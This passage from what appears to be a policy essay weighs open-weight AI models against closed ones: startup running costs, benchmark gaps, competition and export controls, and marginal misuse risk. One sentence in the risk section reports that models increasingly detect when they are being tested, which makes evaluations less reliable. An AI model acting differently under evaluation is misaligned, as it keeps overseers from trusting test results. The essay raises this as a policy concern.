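The government has been more willing to control the chips that models need. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to outside data centers in countries under arms embargoes, and required licenses for five more countries. The rule might slow foreign developers of open models who rent those chips, but it doesn't affect weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce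 the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

A future government that wanted to license model weights would also face a First Amendment question. The NTIA expected fewer legal challenges to a restriction based on what a model does, such as evading human control, than to one based on what it expresses. Courts have not yet settled the question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

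## Points of disagreement and the evidence since 2024

Engine and the NTIA disagreed about how much open weights increase competition in the AI industry and whether open models might eventually need their own rules.

### The cost of running a model

A startup that downloads an open model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates the training cost of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Meta used 3.3 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices.

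A benchmarking project at the Belgian research center imec measured the running costs in July 2026 and published the results as aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026). It gave several models the same 64 programming tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved 63.3% of them, and Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8 solved 62.5%. Running GLM-5.2 on a rented server with eight Nvidia B200 chips took 101 minutes and cost $71.23. The same tasks cost $92 through GLM's own API and $98 through Anthropic's.

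Renting looks cheaper, but only while the server is busy. A startup that keeps it all month also pays for nights and weekends. The break-even point follows from aistack's figures:

- Through GLM's API, a task costs $92 / 64, or about $1.44.
- The rent comes to $5.29 per chip-hour, so eight chips cost about $30,900 for a month of 730 hours.
- The startup therefore needs about 21,500 tasks a month ($30,900 / $1.44) before renting is cheaper.

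At the measured pace, the server could finish about 27,750 tasks a month, so it would have to be busy 77% of the time to break even with the API. According to aistack, even well-run servers for this kind of work are rarely busy more than 25–35% of the time. A startup with 20 programmers who each send 20 tasks per working day would generate about 8,400 tasks a month. The API would cost it about $12,000 a month, well under half the server's rent.

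Chip rental prices have since risen. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on November 28. Companies that own their chips pay far less. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* gives a figure of $1.73 an hour for the largest cloud companies, based on July data. The table applies all three prices to the same tasks and API bill.

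| Cost of one B200 per hour | Server per month | Break-even, tasks per month | Share of the server's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.73 (large cloud company, own chips) | $10,100 | 7,000 | 25% |
| $5.29 (rented, July 2026) | $30,900 | 21,500 | 77% |
| $9.52 (rented, late November 2026) | $55,600 | 38,700 | 139% |

At the November price, renting a server costs more than using the API at any volume, because the server cannot finish enough tasks to cover its rent. This assumes that the API price has not changed since July, and some providers may rent chips for less than the index price. The aistack team expects that tuning the software settings can sometimes double a server's output, which would lower the November break-even point to about 70% of capacity.

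The result also depends heavily on the model. Qwen3.6, a small model, runs on a single chip. Renting that chip for the 64 tasks cost $1.62, compared with $57.67 through the API at a list price with no discount for repeated text, but the model solved only 37.1% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 41.9% and cost $7.19 on rented chips, but only $2.13 through DeepSeek's own API. The API cost works out to about 8 cents per solved task, compared with $2.45 for Opus 4.8. A startup whose tasks are easy enough can therefore save a lot of money without renting chips.

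Two companies' experiences fit this pattern. Revolut, a financial technology company with 80 million customers, runs GLM for 2,000 engineers on 56 B200 chips. Its head of AI operations puts the cost at 30 cents per million tokens, about a tenth of what Revolut used to pay Anthropic and OpenAI, according to BigGo Finance's *Revolut's David Abitbol Says Self-Hosted GLM Models Cut AI Coding Costs 90%* (2026). According to the headline of Hale's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* (2026), Revolut cut out Claude entirely, but BigGo Finance reported that engineers still use it for the hardest problems. By contrast, the firm in Downing's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (2026) paid $13,200 a month for four chips, double its Claude bill, and could not beat DeepSeek's list price.

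### Who uses open models

Good data on startups are scarce. Gupta, in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, cites a survey by the research firm Futurum, which found that 42% of businesses ran open-weight models in production, mostly for routine or sensitive work. That figure covers businesses in general and doesn't show how much they saved. There seems to be no comparable survey of startups, so Engine's claim that startups benefit especially remains untested.

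The price gap explains much of the interest. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. American companies were mixing in Chinese models to save money (Constantin, 2026, *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk*). But low prices can be temporary. In August, DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's price to $3.96 per million tokens at peak times (Constantin, 2026, *DeepSeek price increase lands with a Claude Code rival*).

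Open weights give customers some protection here, because other companies can offer the same model. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, 2026. Two days later, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers. Amazon charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and the cheapest provider charged 10% less. With a closed model, the developer decides who may sell access.

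A startup that uses one of these hosts still sends its data to another company. Keeping the data in-house costs more. In a test Gupta reports, running Ergo on a rented server cost about twice as much as using Amazon's service. A startup that handles medical records may find this worth paying, but it would then be choosing open weights for control rather than to save money.

### The gap between open and closed models

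A cheap model is useful only if it can do the task. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with leading open and closed models on twelve tests, three of which were Amazon's own. The table shows how much the gap in performance depends on the task.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, coding) | Ergo, 65.4 | Opus 5.5, 85.3 |
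| Terminal-Bench Science (public, science) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own, long tasks) | Ergo, 20.5 | Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

On all four tests, the best open model beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models. Open models are therefore roughly a generation behind. In July, aistack put the lag at a couple of months, which is shorter than the estimates the NTIA received in 2024. Withers (2024) had warned in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, filed in the same docket, that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

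But a generation can matter a lot. A startup that sells AI agents for long, complicated projects would give up most of the available performance by choosing an open model, while one that needs short pieces of code would give up little or nothing.

Public tests may also overstate some models' abilities. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 solved 86.4% of aistack's tasks, far more than Opus 4.8, but the aistack team cautioned that the tasks may have been in Kimi K3's training data. Amazon avoided that problem by keeping its own test data out of Ergo's training. But it drew the test tasks from its own businesses, so they may favor a model that Amazon built.

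### Chinese models and Amazon's Ergo

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison. Ergo led on the ninth and on Amazon's three private tests. Gupta reports that Matt Wood, a senior Amazon executive, said at the launch that there had been no competitive American open-weight model.

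Ergo gives American startups a fallback if Chinese models are banned, though switching would still mean worse performance in some areas. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Ergo scored 46.2 and Kimi scored 63.3. American limits on the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent would affect startups more slowly. They could lead to fewer or weaker new models, and a startup that relies on an old model falls behind as closed models improve. Supply also depends on a few large companies continuing to give away models that are very expensive to make.

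### Does this make startups more competitive?

Engine expected openness to strengthen competition throughout the AI industry. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in a policy brief that open models help competition and innovation and distribute power, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). In a longer paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues expected more competition among products built on AI models, but thought open models unlikely to reduce concentration in chips and computing. On concentration, they cited David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, who also argue that large firms can use openness to entrench themselves.

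The chip prices support the critics. In July a startup renting B200s paid about three times what they cost a large cloud company that owned them. An open model does not reduce that difference, and it may even help the companies that own chips by increasing demand for them.

Ergo is a fair test of the entrenchment argument. Amazon optimized it for its own chips, according to TechCrunch reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and sells access to it through its cloud service. Amazon can therefore profit from Ergo without charging for the weights. But customers can easily leave for one of the eight other providers, so Amazon hasn't gained much power over any one customer so far.

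A more basic problem with Engine's claim is that open models are cheap for everyone, including the startups' larger rivals. If a startup and a bank both cut their AI costs by 90%, the startup can afford to try more things, but it has no new advantage over the bank. It may even fall behind, because self-hosting saves money only at high volume, and Revolut has that volume. Startups gain most where training costs or dependence on a closed supplier had kept them out of a market.

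To settle the question, researchers could follow several hundred similar startups for a few years and record which models they use, their full cost per completed task, and whether they survive and win customers from larger firms. Startups choose their models for reasons that also affect their success, so a simple comparison could mislead. Sudden changes, such as DeepSeek's price rise or the release of Ergo, would give better evidence because they change the cost of open models much more for some companies than for others. Researchers could also check whether closed developers cut their prices when a good open model appears.

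### The case for limits on open models

Several commenters in the NTIA's docket wanted developers or the government to keep more control over AI models. Anthony Barrett, a researcher on AI risk, favored staged release, and RAND favored structured access. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University wanted the government to prepare export controls in case it needed them. OpenAI stressed that a developer who keeps the weights can cut off malicious users.

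The best argument from those who favor delay is that nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model, and users can remove its safeguards. If a developer holds back a harmless model for six months, startups lose only six months of using it. Even a small chance that a model is dangerous can therefore justify some delay, provided the harm would be severe enough.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) centered the debate on weighing the risks and benefits of open release against other ways to achieve the same goals. Engine's use-based approach has no step for this comparison, since it relies on enforcement against users after release.

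Suppose a delay had left Ergo available only through Amazon's own service for the first three months. If Amazon had charged the same price, startups would have paid about 11% more than at the cheapest host, and they could not have run Ergo privately. That would be a modest burden for most startups but a heavy one for any that must keep their data in-house. Without competing hosts, however, Amazon might have charged more. Permanent structured access would be much worse for startups, because hosts would never begin to compete.

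### Marginal risk since 2024

Kapoor and colleagues gave the most careful argument against assuming that open models are dangerous. They wanted anyone claiming a risk to name the threat and the likely attacker, describe the risk and defenses that exist without open models, and show what risk open models add. The analysis should also cover how hard the added risk would be to defend against and state any uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that these six studies were insufficient to show an added risk, though not necessarily wrong.

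They also analyzed two threats themselves. They judged that open models add little risk from software that finds security flaws automatically, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. For fake intimate images, they found considerable added risk and few good defenses. They thought authorities could still act against versions made specially for this purpose, although restricting the models in general is no longer practical because they can run on a phone or laptop.

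Kapoor and colleagues' method is sound, but some of their 2024 results are out of date. They assumed that defenders against hacking would keep better access to the latest tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically. By 2026 the US government considered some closed models' hacking abilities serious enough to test before release. If open models match those abilities within a generation, defenders have only that long to find and fix the flaws the models could exploit.

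The NTIA's finding that no model gave more help with weapons than the internet also no longer describes the best models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Opus 4 was a closed model, so Anthropic could monitor its use. The best open models now outperform Claude models much newer than Opus 4 at coding. That doesn't prove they are as good at biology, but it would be unwise to assume they are not.

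Most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with closed ones and existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. The framework recommends basing the amount of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. The scrutiny a model gets would then depend heavily on the choice of test, since Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model in Amazon's comparison on DeepSWE but is far behind on science.

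A marginal-risk test can also miss a large total increase in risk when developers release models often. If each new model makes an attack 5% easier than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the attack is 63% easier. A regulator would therefore need to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

### Rules based on what a model can do

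Engine and its critics could both accept a government rule requiring developers to test for a few severe dangers before taking any step they cannot reverse. The rule would apply to both open and closed models, though it would delay open ones more, because a developer can withdraw an API but cannot recall published weights. But the duty to test would fall on companies that train very large models, such as Amazon, rather than on the startups that download them.

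Such a rule would not cover the leading developers of open models, because the United States cannot make Moonshot test Kimi, though it can require tests of Ergo. This objection is weaker for dangers where American models are ahead, and it would be much weaker if China adopted similar tests.

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement about risk. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use an open model without its safeguards, a closed model with its normal safeguards, or only the internet, then compare how well they do on harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as making a weapon. For hacking, investigators could record which models criminals use and whether the developer of a closed model would have caught them. If open models gave no extra help even at their current level of ability, Engine's case against special rules would be much stronger. If they helped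 novices substantially, punishing misuse afterwards would not be enough.
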